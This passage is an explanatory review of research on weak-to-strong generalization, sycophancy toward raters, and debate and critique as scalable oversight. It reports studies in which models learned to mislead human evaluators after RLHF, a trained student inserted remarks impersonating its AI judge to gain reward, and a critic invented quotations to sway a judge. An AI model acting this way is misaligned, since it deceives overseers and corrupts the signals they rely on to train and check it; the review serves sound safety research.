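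A limited number of labels can keep a student from copying its supervisor's errors, even without a penalty or early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave a linear student the same capacity and training method as its supervisor. The student still outperformed the supervisor when the number of weak labels was within a certain range. With too few labels it learned too little of the truth, and with too many it could reproduce the supervisor's noise. When the student had more features than its supervisor, the filtering of this noise depended on whichever was scarcer, labels or features.

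Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models. In large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in 2025, adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. The pattern also fits the falling scores that Burns and colleagues saw during training.

These filters mainly remove noise, the errors that would have been different if the supervisor had seen other training examples or started from other random features. They do much less to remove errors that any similar supervisor would make. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a linear student can filter out noise from its supervisor's training, but that the supervisor's structural limits restrict what the student can achieve. A misconception that most raters share is closer to a structural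 limit than to noise. Early stopping could even favour a simple bias, such as a preference for long answers, if the student learns it quickly.

### Why did larger students copy fewer errors?

A more expressive student can represent more patterns, including more of its supervisor's errors. The inherited-error picture therefore seems to predict that larger students copy more errors, but in the GPT-4 family, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Part of that trend may come from the larger students' better knowledge. The rest probably depends on the difference between patterns a student can represent and patterns it learns easily, which the inherited-error picture leaves out.

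*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives the clearest case of a student not inheriting its supervisor's errors. The student can represent its supervisor perfectly and fits every one of the supervisor's labels, which are barely more accurate than coin tosses. Given enough of these labels, it still becomes almost perfectly accurate on new questions.

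This works because the student has more features than labels, so many settings of its weights fit the training data, and training selects the one with the smallest weights. To change an answer by 1, a prominent feature of size 10 needs a weight of 0.1, while a faint feature of size 0.1 needs a weight of 10. The true pattern is prominent in the student's features, so the student can learn it with small weights. It fits the wrong labels by spreading small adjustments over many faint features, and these adjustments hardly affect its answers to new questions.

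Wu and Sahai expect, but don't prove, that copying returns under two conditions. One is that the labels far outnumber the student's features. The other is that the supervisor's errors follow a pattern moderately prominent to the student, and the student sees enough labels to learn it.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for squared error. They separate a model's *principal* representations, roughly the strong patterns that a limited sample captures reliably, from the weaker ones. Even a student that fits its training labels closely repeats an error on new questions only if the error falls within the student's principal representations. They also derive a measure of how much the student's principal representations cover that the supervisor's do not. The measure can be computed without true labels, and it correlated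 strongly with students' results across eight datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 large language models. It predicts how well students do but doesn't count the errors they copy.

Neither result by itself explains why copying should fall as students grow. *Discrepancies are Virtue* supplies a possible reason. Earlier research found that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions to represent a given task, and fewer dimensions leave less room for a supervisor's errors. Let *d*<sub>w</sub> and *d*<sub>s</sub> be the numbers of dimensions that the supervisor and student use, *o* the overlap between them, *n* the number of true labels that trained the supervisor and *N* the number of weak labels. The supervisor's error from noise is proportional to *d*<sub>w</sub>/*n*, and the student's to

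*o*/*n* + (*d*<sub>s</sub>/*N*) × (*d*<sub>w</sub> − *o*)/*n*.

The student inherits all the supervisor's noise in the dimensions they share but only a fraction *d*<sub>s</sub>/*N* of the rest, where *d*<sub>s</sub> is the number of dimensions the student uses and *N* is the number of weak labels. If the supervisor uses 100 dimensions, the student uses 20, they share 10, and there are 2,000 weak labels, the student inherits about 11% of the supervisor's noise. The paper's example is a supervisor that identifies a car's make from its bodywork and a student that reads the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about bodywork look random relative to the logos, so they largely average out.

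This is the most direct explanation of the trend, but it applies only to noise, and only when both models are capable of the task. Prominence could also explain why Burns and colleagues' students seemed to struggle to fit a smaller model's errors but readily copied those of a supervisor built from the students' own features.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured which of them accounts for the trend in the GPT-4 family. One test would be to train students of several sizes on increasing numbers of weak labels. If Wu and Sahai are right, every student should eventually go back to copying its supervisor's errors, but larger students should need more labels first.

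With human supervisors the trend could still reverse, as discussed earlier, because common misconceptions may be prominent in a model trained on human writing.

### How far do the theorems apply to language models?

Most of these results concern linear models with fixed features, whereas fine-tuning can change every layer of a language model. Researchers usually defend applying the results to language models by arguing that fine-tuning often moves the weights only slightly. A small change in the weights alters the model's output almost linearly, so the model behaves like a linear one whose features are the rates at which its output changes with each weight. Xue and colleagues' experiments support this argument, because their measure still worked when they fine-tuned whole language models.

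There is also evidence that features do change. Burns and colleagues found larger gains when they updated the whole model than when they trained only a linear layer on top. They also found that fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to read, which could not have happened if the features had stayed fixed.

Some theorists have begun to model such changes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that a student that learns new features can outperform its supervisor under a loss suited to classification. Moniri and Hassani show that, in a simplified network, a student can learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its supervisor while keeping harder knowledge from pretraining. Their analysis doesn't address the possibility that a misconception is also easy to learn.

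Using squared error is another limitation, because users usually care whether an answer is right. More disagreement guarantees a larger minimum improvement in squared error, but not in the number of right answers, as the example of students A and B showed.

The theorems also describe a student that fits a fixed set of labels. In RLHF, that student is the reward model. The language model is then trained to find answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model's average error is a poor guide to which answers it will find. If the essay model from the start of this section served as the reward model, its squared error would be only 9, but a language model trained on its scores could gain 6 points on every short essay by making it long, without improving the content.

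## Could sycophancy toward overseers limit what they can teach?

A reward model that has learned its raters' mistakes gives a language model higher scores for repeating them. If the raters make those mistakes consistently, training on their ratings may limit how accurate the language model can become, however much it knew beforehand.

1. Raters give higher marks to answers they believe.
2. Some of their beliefs are wrong in predictable ways.
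3. A capable model can learn to predict which wrong answers they believe.
4. On those questions the wrong answer earns more than the right one, so further training teaches the model to give it.

The result would be sycophancy towards overseers, the people whose judgements train the model, as opposed to the users who talk to it.

### An 80% ceiling

Suppose a supervisor answers a large set of yes-or-no questions and gets 30% of them wrong. On 20% of the questions, she holds a mistaken belief and would give the same wrong answer every time. On another 10%, she makes random mistakes. Before training, the student knows the right answer to 95% of the questions.

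With enough marks, the student learns the supervisor's usual answer to each kind of question. Her slips follow no pattern, so they average out, and the student gives her usual answer every time. That answer is right on 80% of the questions, so the student finishes 10 points above its supervisor and 15 points below where it started.

A developer who saw only the supervisor's marks would think training had gone well. Her marks match her usual answers 90% of the time, so a student that learns to give those answers appears to score 90%, while one that answered every question correctly would score only 70%. Even a developer with the true answers might find the PGR reassuring. If the student's true accuracy is 80%, the supervisor's is 70% and the strong ceiling is 95%, PGR is (80 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.4.

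A more capable student would still finish at 80%, and so would one given more marks. More careful supervisors who shared her beliefs wouldn't help either. If they never made careless mistakes, they would be right 80% of the time, and their student would only match them.

The figure rests on these assumptions:

- Only her marks decide what training rewards. An answer key or a test that overruled her would remove the limit.
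- The student can predict her mistakes. If it could predict only half of them, and knew the truth about the rest, it would score 90%.
- Training continues long enough to override what the student already knew.
- Later questions involve the same mistaken beliefs as the training questions.
- Her beliefs stay the same. A good explanation from the student might correct one of them, while a misleading explanation might give her a new false belief and push the ceiling below 80%.

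In most weak-to-strong experiments, students repeated only some of their supervisors' errors, so the second or third assumption probably failed. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answer trivial to predict by writing it into the prompt, the students' performance dropped almost exactly to the supervisor's level.

### Would knowledge from pretraining survive?

A student that learned the truth in pretraining might simply keep it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealised form of preference training that shows when this would happen:

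new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e<sup>β*r*</sup>

Here *r* is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. The raters in the earlier example prefer the distance explanation of the seasons nine times in ten, so its score is ln 9 higher than the tilt explanation's. Each increase of 1 in β therefore multiplies the odds of the distance explanation by 9. If the model gives only these two explanations, and the wording doesn't affect the score, the probability that it gives the wrong one changes with β as follows.

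| Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.8% | 7% |

Firm knowledge slows the damage and may prevent most of it if training is light, but training still pushes the model toward whichever answer scores higher. Pretraining therefore protects a model best against mistakes it would almost never make unprompted, and less well against popular misconceptions.

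### Stated opinions and absorbed beliefs

Researchers have measured sycophancy many times, but mostly as deference to an opinion the user states in the prompt. The ceiling argument is about beliefs that a model has learned from its raters and repeats even when the prompt contains no opinion.

The same ratings can produce both problems. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that a rater may prefer a reply that agrees with the user simply because she shares the user's misconception. The paper conjectures that this bias, which it calls self-agreement, is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person always shares the prompt's opinion. If so, using separate raters should help with one user's unusual opinions but do little about a misconception that most people hold.

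### Do raters reward agreement?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave early evidence that models defer to users' stated opinions. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. Models trained with human feedback tended to take the user's side.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found similar behaviour in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked directly. These tests measure deference, and the poem test shows that a model can defer to a user while retaining the correct information.

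Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data to find out whether human raters encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

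A preference for agreement isn't always a mistake, because agreement is sometimes deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement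 seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what instructions they are given.

These averages are modest, but the ceiling argument depends on the share of questions on which raters reliably prefer the wrong answer. It can hold even if raters don't prefer falsehoods on average. In the 80% example, the supervisor is right on four questions out of five.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* estimates something close to that share. For each question where a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where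 agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This experiment again tests deference, because the user's wrong answer appears in every prompt.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing raters' own beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. For each prompt, crowd workers chose between a reply that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The workers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest ones.

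The researchers then measured how using such a judge affects sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one the judge rated highest. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always rated truthful replies above sycophantic ones still chose a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. The Claude 2 preference model did so about 75% of the time. Both judges chose from the same kind of replies, so the difference of about 50 percentage points came from the judging. The experiment mixes the two problems, since the model responded to a stated opinion while the workers relied on their own beliefs. It also involved no training, so it doesn't show that a model would repeat the misconceptions when nobody mentions them.

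### Which stage of training teaches agreement?

Most sycophancy may not begin in preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used Perez and colleagues' opinion test, a test of how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and a test of how far it protects a user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the sycophancy scores, in per cent, for one of the models, OLMo 3.

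| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Matching stated opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protecting self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Preference training raised all three scores for OLMo 3, but only one of the six scores for the other two models. The four increases averaged 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training.

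The results weaken the simple account in which raters' choices create sycophancy. They weaken the ceiling argument less, because supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to reproduce answers that somebody wrote or selected, including any mistakes. All three tests put the user's view or self-image in the prompt, so they can't show when a model absorbs a belief that no user has stated.

### Misleading raters when nobody states an opinion

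Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) removed the stated opinion in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge work that a model produced before and after preference training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to check it. The researchers knew the correct answers.

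| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on evaluations of such answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

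The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the question task, the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

A later review in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the results for passage questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the passage. They reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The reviewers did not repeat the human evaluations.

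The cut passages also make the experiment a poor test of the ceiling. The ceiling argument is about a student that knows the answer but learns to give its supervisor's answer instead, whereas the student in the passage task usually had no way of knowing the answer.

The programming result is more relevant. People in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although it had never seen those tests. The reviewers found truncated text here too, in roughly a third of the problems, but did not rerun the training. Even if the result holds, it shows a model adapting to a predictable weakness in how people check code, which is different from absorbing a false belief they share.

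### Current models

Today's models still defer to stated opinions, some much more than others. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to engineering problems, each with a message from a student who insisted that the solution was wrong. On problems that a model had solved itself, it rejected the correct solution between 1.6% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the model. Some doubt was reasonable, because the student claimed that the professor and the textbook disagreed with the solution. The benchmark also didn't include neutral questions about the same solutions, so it's unclear how much of the rejection came from pressure.

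*FIGS* (2026) tested sycophancy over several turns of conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 49% of samples under the ordinary prompt but on only 7% under a prompt that asked for facts. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 27% to 3%. These drops suggest that the models usually had the better answer available. The same prompt would probably do little about a misconception the model had absorbed, because the model would state it as fact.

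Information about the user can increase deference too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

After training, an overseer's objections can also make a model's work worse. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then contradicted whatever they answered. On average, the models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of trials and a wrong one in 6.1%, and their accuracy fell by about 6 points. A human reviewer who is no better at the task than the model can do more harm than good by asking it to reconsider.

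None of these tests detects an absorbed belief, because each one adds pressure or information about the user and checks whether the model's answer changes. Definitions of sycophancy often exclude absorbed beliefs too. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Under that definition, a model that calmly gave every user the same popular misconception would not be sycophantic.

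A direct test would need a control, as in weak-to-strong experiments. The experimenter would train one copy of a capable model on ratings from people with known misconceptions, train another on the same ratings with the mistakes corrected, and then ask both neutral questions.

### Can developers train sycophancy away?

Developers can reduce deference, at least where they know the right answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. One was sycophancy, which they defined as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger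 model, and the researchers rejected any method that damaged the trained model's general abilities.

The agents tried 221 methods against sycophancy, almost all of which trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best one closed 26% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect scores. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to a model twice the size. But it was the smallest for any of the ten problems, compared with 82% for deception. Each method had only about half an hour of training on one processor, so larger efforts may well do better.

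The study doesn't show that the same approach would remove absorbed beliefs. A benchmark can test whether a model holds to the truth only if its answer key is correct. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because they could test fixes against an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment, and they set aside harder problems such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge. If a benchmark's creators shared the raters' misconception, they would put it in the answer key, and training against the benchmark would strengthen it in the model.

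*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a remedy with the same limitation. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false opinion, and the paper derives the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing such agreement. Developers would need to know which opinions are false to apply it. The penalty also covers only agreement with the user, so it would have no effect when the prompt states no opinion.

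Training against deference could still help on questions that nobody can check, if a model learned a general habit of reporting what it knows no matter who is listening. The habit would help when a model still represents the truth but gives the answer its raters expect. It would not correct a model that had come to believe the raters' misconception, because that model would already be reporting what it believes.

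### Which tasks would the limit bind?

The limit disappears when the reward doesn't depend on a person's beliefs. For example, a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, and a mathematician's opinion of the argument can't change the result. A model rewarded by such a checker has no belief to copy, and it can learn to do things that none of its supervisors could.

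People still have to write down what the computer should check. That is fairly easy for a conjecture with a short, precise statement. Software tests are less complete, because programmers test for the failures they expect. A model rewarded for passing those tests can learn to neglect whatever the tests miss, as the programming experiment suggests. When a reward is meant to track correctness, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats a bias in it as a fault in the specification, so a developer who finds the fault can correct it without changing anybody's beliefs.

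Training on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily make a model more independent elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 matched users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time before its final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards, and 93.5% afterwards. The comparison doesn't explain the increase, but it is a reason to test models separately on judgement-based tasks.

Sycophancy is most likely to limit what overseers can teach when the reward depends only on human judgement, the raters share a mistaken belief, and the model gets enough training to learn that belief. Reviews of complex code for subtle dangers, analyses of economic policy, assessments of research plans and advice about personal conflicts could all meet these conditions. Expert raters would make fewer mistakes, but they can also share false beliefs. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and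 acid, although bacteria cause many of them. A model trained on those doctors' ratings could have learned to dismiss the bacterial explanation even if it had found good evidence for it. A clinical trial would eventually have shown that the doctors were wrong, and the limit is generally weaker when outcomes arrive in time to correct the ratings.

It also matters whether people can still check the work themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, judged that people could still understand the models of that time by reading their work directly. Nobody could check a proof millions of lines long that way. Work on that scale is safe to reward when a program can verify it, but raters of a similarly complex policy analysis or safety review would have to rely on what they already believed.

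A single project can contain both kinds of task. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but mathematicians still judge which conjectures are worth pursuing. A model trained on those judgements could learn to overlook the same promising ideas they do.

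## Do debate, critique and AI judges remove the errors that a student would copy?

Debate and critique can remove some of a supervisor's predictable errors, but only when the critic can recognize those errors and the supervisor checks the critic's claims. They do little to correct a mistaken belief that the critic shares. They can also add new errors if the supervisor reliably falls for certain kinds of argument.

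Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones. In the formal model of human judges in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a training scheme can correct for random errors by sampling enough answers, but it needs separate protection against systematic errors. For example, the grader with the misconception about the seasons will give the same answer every time.

A good argument might change the grader's mind. In critique, a second model looks for faults in an answer before the supervisor marks it. In debate, models argue opposite sides and the supervisor decides who is right. The aim, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, a critic could tell the grader that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, which the Earth's distance from the sun can't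 explain. She can check the seasons in a weather report, even if she could never have worked out for herself that the Earth's tilt causes them.

Suppose a supervisor holds mistaken beliefs about 200 of 1,000 questions, which limits her student to 80% under the assumptions of the earlier ceiling example. A critic finds sound objections to 160 of those beliefs, and she accepts half of them, which corrects 80 errors. If she also abandons 40 true beliefs because of misleading arguments, she ends up wrong on 160 questions, and the limit rises only to 84%. The 40 new errors are also systematic. If she tends to give way to confident language, a student can learn to write confidently to win her approval.

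### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

Developers often replace the human supervisor with an AI judge, a model that marks other models' answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic improves such a judge's marking. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct after seeing either the solver's argument alone or the arguments of both the solver and a critic. The critic was a second copy of the strong model and was free to agree with the solver.

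The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
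| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (within noise) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (within noise) |

Where the critic helped, it mostly did so by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. The rate of wrong answers accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting whatever the solver argues for is a predictable error that a student would learn to exploit, so the critic reduced a systematic error, not just random noise.

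In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges also checked the answers much less often after reading a critique, and took the critic's opinion as evidence. A judge that does this replaces its own errors with the critic's, and the student then learns those. These results suggest that critique helps only when the critic can spot wrong answers better than the judge can and the judge keeps checking the answers itself. With only five pairs, this remains a hypothesis, and Elasky and colleagues did not train any students on the improved marks.

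### People who expect the model to be right

Early experiments suggested that debate helps human judges. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judges could not read. The judges did significantly better when they heard both sides than when they heard only one person argue. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by supplying missing facts, which is easier than correcting a false belief.

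People who review a capable model's work also tend to assume it is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built this expectation into two studies in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people were given two-option questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. They knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. (It was right on 75% of the questions.) They estimated how likely each answer was, talked with the model, and then gave new estimates. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

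Reading both sides gave people no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Both can be true because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of one percentage point in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of three points on the others.

For training, that exchange may still be worthwhile. Reviewers who always accepted the model's answer would produce labels that were 75% accurate, but every wrong label would repeat one of the model's own mistakes. These reviewers would score the maximum of 100 points on the δ statistic described earlier. Training the model on their labels could not correct anything, because the labels would only repeat its own answers. Labels of the same accuracy that sometimes contradict the model where it is wrong at least give it something to learn.

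Looking things up did not reliably help. In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a hopeful 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, that people working with a model outperformed either working alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. That may be partly because they talked longer about harder questions. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and defer to the model when they don't. This strategy beats either party alone only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

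### Did better judging produce better students?

Debate is easy to add to a weak-to-strong experiment. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a version in which two helper models argue for and against an answer to a science question. The weak supervisor reads their final arguments before it labels the answer, and the strong student trains on the labels.

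*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on students so far. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in the student's favour. This averaged out much of the randomness in the judge's verdicts, even without debate.

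In the debate version, the student also learned to play a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short criticism for the judge. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The team trained another copy of the student on the correct answers to estimate how well it could do without supervision errors.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
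| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Held up |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between supervision by the judge alone and supervision with the correct answers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is measured from the supervisor's own score, and the judge solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself. From that baseline, debate raised PGR from about 0.56 to 0.76.

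Those figures compare each student at its best, and finding that point in training requires the correct answers. A developer without them could easily train too long. The student trained on the judge alone got worse when training continued past its best point. It had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Collecting eight verdicts per solution did not prevent this, since all eight came from a judge with the same weakness. The student trained with a critic present did not develop the same tricks, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

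In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, which swayed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. The team had to limit criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate by default trains a critic to exploit the judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward depended on winning. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With the weaker judge, letting the solver reply brought the student's accuracy almost back to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply.

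Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. This is discouraging for removing misconceptions, because the critic's main task there is to persuade a judge that already favours a different answer.

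A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues gave a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, students became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems and restricted the student's reasoning, which may explain the difference. Neither experiment's results show how many of the judge's mathematical mistakes the student adopted. The DeepMind team also warns that judges may find persuasive nonsense much harder to spot in subjects without definite answers.

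### Judges that make the same mistakes

A critic can't object to an error it doesn't recognise. In the DeepMind debates, a single model played both solver and critic, so both sides shared any false belief it held.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examines how often this could happen between different models. Its similarity measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency but counts agreement differently.

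For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. The total is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Observed agreement is the average over all questions. If every question has *k* options, and the models give the right one average probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

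expected agreement = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*k* − 1).

The last term is the chance that two unrelated models pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models are certain of all their answers, and both get the same 60 of 100 four-option questions right. Error consistency is 1 whatever wrong answers they give to the other 40. CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option, but only 0.32 if they always choose different ones. CAPA is therefore better than error consistency at showing whether two models make the same mistakes or merely fail on the same questions.

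The researchers first used CAPA to study AI judges. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and nine judges marked the answers without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the questions showed how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes matched each judge's. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, but after the researchers controlled for it, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

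The paper compares this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation may be that a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Either way, training a student on these marks rewards it for sharing the judge's mistakes. A judge from another company helps only to the extent that the two models' mistakes differ.

#### Similarity and weak-to-strong gains

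In the paper's weak-to-strong experiments, students gained more from supervisors that were less like them. The correlation between a student's gain and its similarity to its supervisor before training was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two.

These experiments also come close to the measure of copying set out earlier, because the researchers trained a control student on the true answers. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the control got right, the students trained on weak labels answered correctly 71.9% of the time. They therefore gave the supervisor's wrong answer to about 28% of these questions, even though the same model could learn to answer them correctly. Some of that 28% will be chance variation between training runs, but the figure is a more direct estimate of copying than PGR.

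Students also learned things from their supervisors that the control had missed. When the supervisor was right and the control was wrong, students answered correctly 42.2% of the time. This suggests that the strong ceiling is too low, because a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
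| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Usual strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student combined both models' knowledge | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

In these experiments, students gained more from their supervisors' correct answers than they lost by copying the errors. A supervisor with the same blind spots as its student both harms and helps the student less.

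#### Do better models share more errors?

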